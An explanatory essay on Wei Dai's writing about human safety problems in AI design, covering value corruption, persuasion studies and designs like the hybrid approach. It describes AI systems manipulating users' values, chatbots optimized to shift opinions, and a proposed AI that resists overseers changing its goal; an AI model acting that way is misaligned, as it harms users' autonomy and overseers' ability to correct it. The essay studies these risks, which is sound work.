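# Wei Dai on AI design and human safety problems

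## The claim of December 2018 that humans have safety problems too

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for digital cash that Satoshi Nakamoto cited in the Bitcoin white paper. He has since written at length about decision theory, ethics and the risks of artificial intelligence, mostly on the discussion forum LessWrong. In December 2018 he argued there that humans probably have their own versions of known AI safety problems, which he called human safety problems. He concluded that AI designers must take care not to make these problems worse, and that they also have an unusual chance to reduce them.

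The stock example is distributional shift. An AI system may fail in situations outside the range it learned from. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the case of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. The human version is a person in a situation that experience hasn't prepared them for, or more broadly the whole species in a modern world very unlike the one it evolved in. A related failure involves adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone finds by searching for whatever makes a system go badly wrong, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mistakes for something else. The Issawiki entry also has a table, which its writer calls speculative, that pairs reward hacking (an AI collecting its reward without doing what the designers wanted) with drug addiction.

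Alignment research in 2018 mostly treated humans as the fixed standard to which AI should be aligned. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Their DeepMind plan was to train one model on the user's feedback to predict what the user wanted, and to train a second system to earn as much of that predicted reward as possible. Vika (2018) announced the plan on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, and in the comments Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described his own proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each piece. Distillation uses the resulting strong but slow system to train an efficient agent, which is then amplified in turn. The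 hope is that if the process starts from something aligned, and neither step spoils the alignment, the powerful agent at the end will also be aligned.

Much of this work also aimed at corrigible AI, which lets its overseers correct, change or stop it and helps them do so. An overseer is a human whose judgements train, correct or direct an AI. A corrigible system is only as safe as the people who correct it, and Dai later remarked that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

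Wei Dai had raised the matter a few weeks before his December posts, when he asked DeepMind's safety team, in the thread under Vika's announcement, what they thought about users who are not safe agents in general. He wrote that human users are known to be safe only in a narrow range of environments, and that a very intelligent AI might quickly rebuild the user's environment in pursuit of its reward. Jan Leike replied that this was "an obviously important problem" but outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning a single agent to a single user because he considered that the hardest technical part.

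Dai did not accept the boundary. He replied with an example in which the user is itself an AI with a partial utility function, which ranks outcomes sensibly in a small region and elsewhere returns a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation. Under a naive definition, a helper that optimizes this function and ends up outside the sensible region counts as aligned, but many people would find that conclusion unacceptable. If he is right, the single-user problem that Leike wanted to isolate already includes the problem of human safety. Dai agreed that it could be good practice to solve the easier problem first by assuming the user is safe, provided researchers said plainly what would remain unsolved.

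### The paragraph and its argument

Dai's post "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" is dated 13 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). The claim that humans have safety problems too is the first of the three ideas, under the heading "AI design as opportunity and obligation to address human safety problems". Dai covers it in one paragraph of three sentences. He explained at the top of the post that a health problem made typing hard and that he was condensing three posts into one. He named no particular human safety problems in the paragraph, but began to describe some three days later in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". He later quoted the whole paragraph as his short description of the idea.

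In the first sentence, Wei Dai says that many AI safety problems are likely to have counterparts in humans, but gives no argument for this.

In the second sentence, Dai says that researchers should therefore not assume that humans are safe and then try to prove "inductively" that ever more powerful AIs are safe when a team of humans trains them and works with them. An inductive proof in mathematics establishes a first case and then shows that if any case holds, the next one does too. Here the first case is that the humans are safe. IDA has roughly this structure when it starts from a person, though Christiano thought it might start instead from a simple core of corrigible reasoning. If the first case is false, the proof fails even if every later step is valid. The later steps are also doubtful, because each generation of AI changes the world in which the humans judge, and someone who judges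 well when working with a weak system may judge badly with a strong one. Dai credited Christiano with at least trying to address part of this problem, but could not find such an attempt in the DeepMind paper.

In the second half of the same sentence, Dai wrote that designers should ask whether their approach makes human safety problems worse than other approaches would. A system can pass the usual test of alignment and still fail this one. For example, two assistants might both do what their users intend, but one hands over powerful new technologies as fast as users ask for them, while the other first helps users think about the consequences. The two may be equally aligned by the ordinary definition, but the second does better on Dai's test. He offered no way to measure the difference or weigh it against usefulness.

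Readers could easily miss this obligation. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote a weekly digest of alignment research, posted a draft summary under Dai's post, and Dai pointed out that it left the obligation out. Dai said that even aligned AI could make the future worse than it would be if humans became more intelligent by some other means. Shah added the point to the version published in the Alignment Newsletter.

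The third sentence describes the opportunity, offering two proposals that have little in common. One is to transfer power from "probably unsafe humans" to new AIs that designers build from the ground up to be safe. The other is to have AI assist the safety mechanisms humans already possess, such as moral and philosophical reflection. The first proposal takes decisions away from humans, so it needs a standard of safety that does not depend on their judgement. If the designers get that standard wrong, there may be nobody left who can correct it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with corrigibility, which keeps humans in charge. The second proposal leaves people in control and tries to make them better at exercising it, so its main danger is an assistant that steers its user's thinking while appearing to help. Dai does not rank the two proposals in this paragraph, though a reader could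 welcome the second and be appalled by the first.

Shah doubted that either proposal would get far. He found it hard to see how anyone could build a safe AI that did not rely on humans to determine what good behaviour is, so he was pessimistic about AI that could address human safety problems. Dai answered that the conclusion did not follow, because an AI can rely on humans in many ways, some of which put much more stress on human safety than others. That seems right, so the two proposals are better read as parts of a range than as the only options. Dai also said that he had chosen "address" over "solve" so as not to imply that a full solution must exist. He was pessimistic too, but because he expected someone to build an unaligned AI, or an aligned but unsafe one, before anyone had worked these ideas out.

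### How far the analogy holds

The rest of the paragraph depends on its first sentence, which Dai justified in the comments on the second post. He wrote that humans can be seen as a form of machine intelligence, made at least in part of modules like those in machine learning and "designed" by evolution with little foresight. He asked why they would not have similar safety problems.

One commenter questioned the word "problem". An image classifier is mistaken when its label differs from what is in the picture, but human values are themselves the standard, at least for the purposes of alignment, so it is unclear how they could be mistaken. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer. His intuition was that people's values "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations and behave randomly beyond it, and that it would be wrong to treat the random part as what someone really wants. The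 commenter replied that he would expect to be indifferent between two wholly alien situations, rather than rank them at random. Dai then adjusted his account, saying that values apply to people's mental models of the world rather than directly to physical reality, so in a sufficiently alien situation the model-building fails first and there is nothing to evaluate. He suggested that many ineffective charities work in a similar way, as adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does.

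This makes the analogy easier to defend for beliefs than for values. A donor who overestimates a charity is wrong about a fact, but saying that a person's values have gone wrong requires some idea of what that person would endorse after good reflection. Dai's argument relies on such an idea without explaining it.

Shah objected that people have explicit reasoning and some knowledge of what they know, so they ought to be able to notice when an input is designed to fool them. He fully expected quick intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside present environments, but did not think this obvious for explicit reasoning, which has generalized well to conditions far from those in which humans evolved. By contrast, the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers lie very close to the training data. Dai conceded that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements,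 given time and friendly people to talk to. But he said that it is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. Extremely persuasive but false arguments are also likely adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. Shah agreed on balance, but maintained that the case was less clear for humans than for machines.

Christiano agreed that humans behave badly on some inputs, but asked what else the analogy contained. He thought the available remedies looked quite different from those for security holes in machine learning. Dai replied that before he thought of the analogy, he had pictured human failures as something like software bugs, with bad behaviour in rare edge cases. Afterwards he thought that humans probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, "with a lot of bad behavior all around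 that region". Designers can patch rare failures as they turn up, but if the sensible region is small, almost any large and rapid change leads out of it, and powerful AI is expected to bring such change.

The analogy suggests that the island is possible, because machine-learning systems often look like that, but it cannot show which picture is true, because humans differ from those systems in ways that might matter. In a later exchange, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, noted that humans are much smarter than the models on which researchers have found adversarial examples, and that there are many humans, who keep one another in check. The size of the region of sensible behaviour remains an empirical question, and Dai later asked for research that would give "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is".

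### Instinct and reflection

Dai had called moral and philosophical reflection a built-in safety mechanism. A commenter took the opposite view, that reflection tends to lead in dangerous directions and low-level instinct keeps it in check. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, while people feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. Twentieth-century history gives this objection considerable force.

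Dai replied that people's gut instincts were learned from a very narrow set of data, and he gave an example well outside it. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the state first, and does it still help if the player never intends to resume the game? What if the same creatures could be regenerated from a pseudorandom seed, or identical copies are already running elsewhere in the galaxy? Few people have instincts about these questions. Dai added that refusing to shut anything down isn't a safe default, because if that is the wrong answer, it wastes resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

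Another commenter answered the challenge with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who holds that the great wrong is to irreversibly destroy something unique, because doing so deprives everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. On that principle, the player may stop the game after saving it, as long as there is some chance of resuming, and identical copies are expendable. Dai then imagined two isolated computers with one creature in each, where the first creature can press a button to blow up the second computer and get a small reward. The first creature never had access to the other's knowledge, so by this reasoning it loses nothing and should press the button. The commenter replied that he had never claimed the principle held in every imaginable case. Dai's objection, however, rested mostly on an intuition that the experiences of the creature on the other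 computer must count for something.

In the reply where he gave the example of the game, Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong "pretty often". The only remedy he could see was to get better at it, with AI's help if possible. In a later comment he suggested that system 1 (fast intuition) and system 2 (slow deliberate thought) are best seen as safety checks for each other, and that the confusion people feel when the two disagree is a warning.

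This position is better than those Dai and the commenter began with, but Dai soon listed its weaknesses. The two systems can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other, and it is not clear what a person should do once confused. He thought the check might often work against manipulation by other humans, with Nazism and cults among the exceptions, but would probably fail against anything that searched harder for weaknesses. He asked whether machine learning researchers had tried cross-checking between different kinds of system. Shah replied that adversarial examples tend to transfer from one deep-learning architecture to another, so combining several mostly does not help.

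### Early reception

Dai was puzzled that he seemed to be the first person to publicize such an obvious parallel. Earlier, quieter attempts to raise it with people working on machine-learning safety had mostly gone unanswered. He openly wondered whether these people were too narrowly technical, too optimistic, worried about public relations, or under pressure from badly designed institutions.

The replies were milder than Wei Dai's guesses. One commenter said that people did discuss the subject, for instance when talking about misuse and addictive stimuli, but that few described it in terms of machine-learning problems in humans, a framing he found productive. Shah said that people were busy and that papers on this topic felt harder to publish. He added that researchers who hoped to improve safety in step with capabilities could leave the problem for later. Shah read silence as a weak sign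 of agreement. Christiano saw little dispute about the basic claim and supported work on it, but thought he was better placed to work on getting AI to try to do what its users want. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the two posts outlined real problems that he thought the field neglected, and that his disagreements were about how to solve them.

Hardly anyone in these exchanges denied that humans have safety problems. The participants disagreed about how urgent the problems were and whose job it was to address them, and complaining that others have been silent does not settle either question. The claim to priority is also weaker than Dai first made it sound. A few weeks later he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's much older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, clearly took human safety problems into account. Under that proposal, AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew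 more and thought better.

He made that remark under Ngo's (2019) post *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which appeared on 21 January and set out six distinct arguments. The fourth was "the human safety problem", which Ngo credited largely to Dai. In Ngo's version, a human is safe if giving that person absolute power would lead to good futures over the long term. Ngo argued that no human is safe in this sense, so an AI that faithfully extends the values of even a very altruistic person is not enough. The fifth argument covered misuse of AI and accidents with it. Dai objected that the fourth and fifth were aspects of one problem, since human carelessness with a dangerous technology is a human safety problem too. Ngo distinguished them with a thought experiment in which a few wise and benevolent people rule the world with an obedient AI. The ordinary dangers of misuse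 might then disappear while the long-run danger from the rulers' own values remained.

Ngo's formulation is narrower than the December paragraph, which also covered short-term failings and emphasized what designers ought to do. Ngo also thought humanity might be able to postpone the problem until civilization was stable. He later added a note to the post saying that he no longer really regarded the fourth argument as an AI safety problem. The topic is still closely tied to Dai. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page is a stub, and he wrote the first four posts on its list.

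## How AI could corrupt the values of the people it serves

"Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", which Dai published on 16 December 2018, is about value corruption, a change in someone's values that the person would reject after good reflection. Dai uses "human-AI safety" to refer to risks that arise from the interaction of human nature and AI design. He thought an AI could accidentally corrupt its users' values while trying to help them, and that people would also use AIs to corrupt values on purpose.

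### Unintended corruption by aligned AI

An AI that brings rapid change can put its users in situations outside the small range where Dai thought their values make sense. Shah pointed to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several, as a case where people's answers already vary enormously. He also relayed legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's remark that human preferences are specific to the current equilibrium of society. If so, an AI could learn those preferences accurately and then change society so much that they stop making sense. An AI can corrupt values without deceiving anyone if it acts on a user's nearly arbitrary answer and people get used to the result.

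Dai's main worry about power was that AIs could give people so much of it so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. People usually learn to handle power through practice and other people's objections, and someone whose power grows very fast gets little of either. Shah wrote in his newsletter that power might corrupt a person outright, or that the person might, even with their values unchanged, get so excited about new technologies that they develop them without thinking seriously about the consequences.

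Psychologists have long studied whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies by a team led by Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at the school. The team found that power affects behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking, and that it amplifies traits leaders already have. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. They found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour, such as helping others, though the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, explains that some theories predict powerful people care more about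 rules, because rules protect their status.

This evidence counts against the idea that power reliably makes people worse, and somewhat supports the view that it reveals traits they already have. It is less reassuring about AI, because a temporary sense of power in an experiment is very different from years of power that nobody can check, and neither meta-analysis measured whether power permanently changes people's values. Even if power mostly amplifies existing traits, giving a reckless person a lot of it is still dangerous. In that case, handing power over more slowly would help less than Dai's account suggests, and choosing carefully who gets it would help more.

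Dai also worried that AI could offer people options that some parts of their motivational systems can't resist, such as more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. A system that learns from people's choices will tend to find such options, because impulsive choices look the same in its data as choices the person would defend. Shah gave the example of a hedonic paradise where everyone constantly takes recreational drugs that have no side effects. He thought people there would probably never check whether this was what they had wanted.

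An AI can even do damage by asking people what they want. Suppose it describes many possible futures to a user and looks for the one the user rates highest. If the ratings contain errors, many of the highest-rated futures will be ones the user has overrated. Dai wrote that such an AI could "in effect be searching for adversarial examples on our value functions".

An invented example, which is not Dai's, shows roughly how large the effect can be. A familiar option is worth 10 to a person, who judges it correctly. Every unfamiliar option is worth 0, but the person misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The AI shows the person a number of unfamiliar options, and the person picks whatever looks best.

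| Unfamiliar options shown | Average score of the best-looking one | Chance that it beats the familiar option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 | about 21% |
| 100 | about 13 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | about 16 | almost 100% |

With 10 options the person usually keeps the good, familiar one, and with 1,000 they almost certainly swap it for something worthless. The wider search alone causes this, since the AI has told no lies and the person judges each option as well as before. Better judgement would help a lot, because the top score grows only slowly with the number of options. If the standard deviation were 2, the best-looking of 1,000 options would score about 6.5, and the familiar option would almost always win. The example is biased against searching because it assumes that every unfamiliar option is worthless. If a few were worth 30, a person who refused to look would miss them.

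Dai's last case was moral and philosophical argument. An AI could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either at a user's request or in a sincere attempt to help. The same selection effect applies if the AI tries many arguments and keeps the ones that convince people. There is no agreed way to check a moral argument as one can check a proof, so people have to rely mostly on their own judgement. This corruption is especially hard to notice because people who accept a bad argument feel that they have learned something.

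Dai granted that some of this, including new addictions, would happen without AI. But he expected AI to make it much worse by default, because it would speed up the technologies more than the understanding needed to handle them safely.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provided some of the empirical evidence that Dai had asked for. The team, led from the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs and for those in which users left moral judgements or value-laden actions to the AI.

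Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Users mostly invited it by asking Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. They received confident verdicts and seldom pushed back.

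In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of distorted moral judgements or actions. This fits Dai's concern about options that people like but would not endorse, since developers use human approval in training. The effect on training may be small, though. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and found that selecting for high scores did not much change the rate of disempowering responses.

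In the main sample the team found no case in which a user's moral judgement had demonstrably become distorted. They could have detected one only if the user showed signs of it within a single conversation, because they did not follow users across conversations. Their definition of distortion is a bigger problem for Dai's purposes. They counted a value judgement as distorted if it did not fit the person's own values. If months of conversation changed those values, the person's later judgements would fit the new ones and would not be counted as distorted.

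### Deliberate manipulation

In the other half of the post, Dai imagined a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in the owner's favor, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

Dai thought that attackers would have an advantage because their objective is easy to measure. They can check whether the target has accepted the new values, or has started to act in ways that benefit them, and train an AI on the results. A defender has to build an AI that can tell manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear what training signal would teach it to do so. An honest argument against cruelty and a piece of propaganda can both change what someone cares about. One defence would be to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other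 people, who might be repeating what somebody else's AI had told them, but Dai thought this would do great harm to a person's own moral development. Christiano, who rated the problem as less urgent, agreed that deliberating correctly is "much harder than manipulating values".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports the kind of training that Dai had said would be easy. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then generated at least 12 replies and sent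 the one with the largest predicted shift.

This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models. The effect of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

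The experiment supports Dai's claim that attack is easy to train, though the gains were modest and the newest models tested date from early 2025. It provides less direct evidence about defence, because the researchers did not try to train a defender. However, they used an automated fact-checker whose ratings correlated closely with those of professionals (0.84), so at least one part of defence also has a measurable target. Fact-checking would have helped somewhat, because the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of the chatbot's factual claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. But most of the claims were still accurate, and a fact-checker would not flag true statements chosen to support one side.

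Hackenburg and colleagues measured positions on political issues, which can change when someone's factual beliefs change but their values don't. This probably explains most of the shifts they found. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of moral values the listener already holds, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

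*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing values. The researchers asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight minor misdeeds from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each misdeed, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the misdeeds, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

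Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness condition, which covered only 26 of them, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings after neutral chats did not change significantly. Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues concluded from this that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them, though nobody seems to have asked them directly.

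The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how ratings that are extreme by chance tend to move on a second measurement anyway. The neutral condition doesn't control well for this effect because its starting ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale. The researchers report that further analyses ruled the effect out, but a study that assigned the direction at random would be more convincing. Even if the chatbot did cause the change, the experiment only shows that people's verdicts on a few small misdeeds changed over two weeks. It did not test whether their general principles had changed, or whether they would have rejected the change after reflection, which would make it corruption in Dai's sense.

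### The advantage of simple values

Dai saw a further imbalance between people who think their values are simple and settled and people who are morally uncertain. As examples of the first group, he gave people who only want to maximize humanity's level of technology or the glory of their god. They don't think they need more moral development, so they can tell their AI to block every message that might change their values. People who suspect they may be wrong need outside arguments to improve, so they can't block all such messages and remain open to attack. If the contest goes on long enough, the values that survive will be the ones that were easiest to protect, whether or not they were good.

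Shah replied that this was one instance of a more general problem, in which competing superintelligent AIs could do bad things even if each was aligned, much as countries now risk nuclear war. He asked why Dai had singled out value corruption. He preferred to avoid getting into such a contest, though he admitted this looked very hard.

Dai answered that solving the general problem might not solve this one. AIs might become very good at cooperating, and might even merge securely and verifiably, so that their owners no longer had anything to fight over. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If people with simple values are better at manipulating others and protecting themselves, they will have more power when the bargaining starts, and the merged AI will give their values more weight. This is a good reason to treat value corruption separately,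 but it does not count against Shah's preference for avoiding the contest, because avoiding it would also prevent the manipulation.

### Whether an aligned AI would prevent the problem

Cyberbyte, the commenter who had asked how human values could be mistaken when they are themselves the standard, added that any value a person holds for its own sake is arbitrary, since by definition there is no further reason for it. Dai thought that some values were less arbitrary than others. He gave the examples of values about familiar situations that someone learned as a child, and values with a deep philosophical justification. Both seemed to him less arbitrary than a value someone has only because cosmic rays once hit their brain. He thought random extrapolations of values into strange situations were more like the cosmic ray case, and he hoped that philosophical reasoning could show whether there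 is a right way to extend the sounder values to new cases. His reply relies on an intuition about which origins discredit a value, and Cyberbyte could reasonably have asked for more justification.

Cyberbyte also objected that Dai evidently believes it is wrong to corrupt people's values, so an AI aligned with Dai would believe it too. If Dai can foresee the danger, a far more intelligent AI should be able to foresee it and try hard to avoid it.

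Dai replied that other people may not have thought of the problem or may not care about it, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would not care either. Cyberbyte saw this as ordinary misalignment between those AIs and Dai's values, which anyone has to expect when other people own AIs too. Dai answered that those people are probably mistaken not to care about value corruption, so helping them correct the mistake would be good for everyone. He also admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. This admission is awkward because his opponents could say the same about him.

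His better reply, for the case where both the user and the AI do care, was that the AI will face many choices it can't settle from what it knows about the user. It may not know how to ask without risking corruption. A very cautious AI may be paralysed or keep settling for poor options that seem safe, while a less cautious one may corrupt the user "even though it's trying hard not to". Cyberbyte said that this was a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in anyone's values, and that the AI could put off the decision while it gathered information. But the AI needs to know, among other things, what the user would think after considering the question. The direct way to find out is to make the user consider it, which may corrupt them.

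Another commenter thought the problem might be either unsolvable or not real. If people can never recognize the situations in which their values go wrong, nobody can solve it. If they can, their complete values are sound after all, and an AI that models people accurately will be sound too. But people often recognize such situations late, or only in good conditions. Someone may realize after ten years, or while staying with friends, that an addiction is harming them, and stop believing it a week later. An AI that could predict all these judgements would still need a way to decide which to trust.

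## Designs that do not assume a safe overseer, 2018 and 2019

The second idea in Dai's post of 13 December 2018, which he called a hybrid approach, was a way for an AI to choose which human judgements to trust. It relies on idealized humans, who are modelled in a safe environment and meet new experiences only when they choose to. They might be simulated people in a comfortable virtual world where nobody tries to manipulate them and nothing forces them to decide before they are ready.

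### The hybrid approach

The AI's final goal is defined by what these idealized humans would conclude after long reflection. Nobody could run such a simulation in 2018, so at first the AI can't work out what its goal requires. Its designers therefore give it the hint that real humans are good evidence of what the idealized ones would say. The AI learns from real people in the usual ways, for example by imitating them or inferring their values from their choices, but only as a means to its final goal. Once it is capable enough, it computes the idealized humans' conclusions directly and stops depending on real humans.

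Under the hybrid approach, the AI's goal doesn't change when its users' values go wrong, as it would if the AI simply aimed at whatever they value. Only the AI's evidence about the goal gets worse, so it has a chance to recover later.

In Shah's draft summary, the AI turned to the idealized humans when real people began to contradict one another. Dai said it should do so as soon as it could, because real people might all go wrong in the same direction. Even before then, he said, the AI should assume that real people might become corrupt at any time in ways it can't yet detect. It should therefore protect itself from them, and in particular resist any attempt by them to change its final goal.

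This is a serious drawback, because an AI that resists such changes is not corrigible. Corrupted users would try to change the goal, but so would engineers who had found a mistake in the definition of the idealized humans, and an AI that can't detect corruption can't tell the two groups apart. The designers would have to get the definition right the first time. Christiano thought there need be no conflict, because an AI can be corrigible by anyone, and people in the real world may not be the best choice. He also thought that IDA could produce an AI that was corrigible by idealized humans. But the people who built such an AI would still be unable to stop it. Dai thought some tension remained, since even idealized humans are not perfectly safe.

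Shah had a different worry. He said he would often trust people who were in a situation over idealized humans reasoning about it from afar. His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known it would be very unpleasant, but he still learned something from the experience. Shah also argued, using Dai's own concept, that real people's circumstances are a distributional shift for someone who has only lived in a safe simulation.

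Christiano replied that idealized humans who think an experience would improve their views can choose to have it. Dai agreed, and said the difference is that nobody forces strange new situations on them before they are ready. Shah, who had thought the purpose was to keep people away from dangerous experiences altogether, withdrew his objection. He kept a smaller one, that an idealized human might refuse to be waterboarded even though the experience matters for deciding what should happen to real people. Christiano mentioned two related problems, that idealized humans might conclude they are in a simulation and behave differently, and that they might look after themselves instead of the real people they stand for. Another commenter added that the models of humans might be inaccurate, and so make worse decisions than real people would in the same safe environment.

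### Trained supervisors and ordinary users

Shah hoped to train the humans who supervise AIs until they no longer had these safety problems, which he said would make the technical work "a lot easier". Each AI would have one or more highly trained supervisors. It would learn from their patterns of reasoning to consider whether people were ready for a technology before providing it, so the supervisors would not necessarily rule on every request.

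Dai asked whether the supervisors would also act as a cabal, stopping anyone else from running an AI without the same training. Shah said "Probably?" and that he hadn't thought about it much. Dai answered that such powerful posts carry a high risk of corruption, and that training that reliably prevents it would be hard to find. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it was fatal. Judging by the research on power, choosing the supervisors carefully might help more than training them.

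Christiano said the discussion was mixing up the humans who train the AI with its ordinary users. Humans train the AI because nobody understands corrigible reasoning well enough to write it down. Designers have to deal with these trainers' safety problems for the AI to end up trying to help its users at all. Training the trainers would help, but designers would also have to use them in ways that tolerate whatever flaws remain. Trained supervisors can't take the place of ordinary users, because the AI exists to get those users what they really want. In the thread under Dai's next post, Christiano mentioned technologies, insights and policies that might help people deliberate well or relieve the outside pressures that distort their values. Shah said he had been thinking only of the trainers. His proposal therefore protects users only as far as the trainers' caution carries over into the AI.

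Dai then asked whom the finished AI would obey. Christiano imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the system to work out what an agent should do to be corrigible to that visitor. Dai objected that Google would not let a visitor modify the AI or shut it down, and that the AI would refuse to explain how to hack into a bank. He suggested calling it "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". In this setup, the company has the power to correct the AI, so the flaws of the people who run the company matter as much as those of the users.

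### Why philosophy might fall behind

The third idea in the December post was differential progress, which means speeding up some kinds of intellectual progress more than others. Dai thought several approaches to alignment would speed up work whose results are easy to check, and that philosophy might not be that kind of work. He explained this using the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems from theoretical computer science.

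The bottom level of the hierarchy contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The next level, NP, contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be very slow to find, such as fitting hundreds of lessons into a school timetable. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some x passes a test, written ∃x R(x). One level up, the task is to decide whether some x passes the test against every y, written ∃x ∀y R(x, y). A general who wants a plan that works against every possible enemy response faces this kind of problem. Seeing the plan isn't enough to confirm that it works, because someone still has to consider all the responses. Each higher level adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀, as in ∃x ∀y ∃z R(x, y, z).

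Philosophical arguments look somewhat like this. A good argument has to survive every counterargument. Each counterargument may have an answer, and that answer may be open to further objections. The comparison is loose, since philosophical questions are not formal problems with a measurable size, but it explains why an AI trained on work that humans can check might improve much faster at engineering than at ethics.

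Dai gave an example of how this could be dangerous. In a world without nuclear weapons, someone creates an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several nations have the AI, and it is aligned to its user, they will probably get the weapons sooner and the world will be worse off.

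A commenter asked whether choosing a better approach to alignment could prevent this, since an AI that serves its user would soon acquire whatever abilities it lacked. Dai agreed that this was an issue. He suggested first building AIs that are especially good at making agreements with one another, so that they could agree not to develop the weapons. But he wasn't sure such agreements would hold if users could always override them. If all else failed, he wrote, the only solution might be to stop developing AI, an option he later favoured.

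### Five ways to get philosophy right

An aligned AI can also help people make a philosophical mistake on a huge scale. If a civilization wrongly decided that simulated minds can't suffer, it might create billions that do, even if all its AIs did exactly what their users wanted.

On 10 February 2019 Dai published two posts about philosophy and AI. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argued that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He listed five ways this might happen:

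- **People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.** Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without reaching final solutions.
- **People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program an AI to do it.** Dai wanted researchers to try this but thought the chance of success was small.
- **An AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of them.** The hybrid approach belongs here. Dai doubted that machine learning could capture everything that matters in human reasoning.
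- **Humanity stops technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy.** This is the Long Reflection, which Dai thought he had first heard of in an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. It would require worldwide coordination despite strong competitive pressures.
- **AIs are corrigible to their users, some of whom care about philosophy.** The AIs keep these users safe and get them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. This works only if enough users care and if ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime. Dai had written about human safety problems partly to show how hard it would be to keep such users safe.

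One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, but that finding only hard solutions after years of searching is some evidence that the problem is difficult. The commenter, who had a background in physics, answered that Soviet physicists had rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. The approach went on to produce the most precise theory in physics, he said, and the inconsistency is still unresolved. He suspected that adequate progress in alignment might not require solving all the philosophical problems either.

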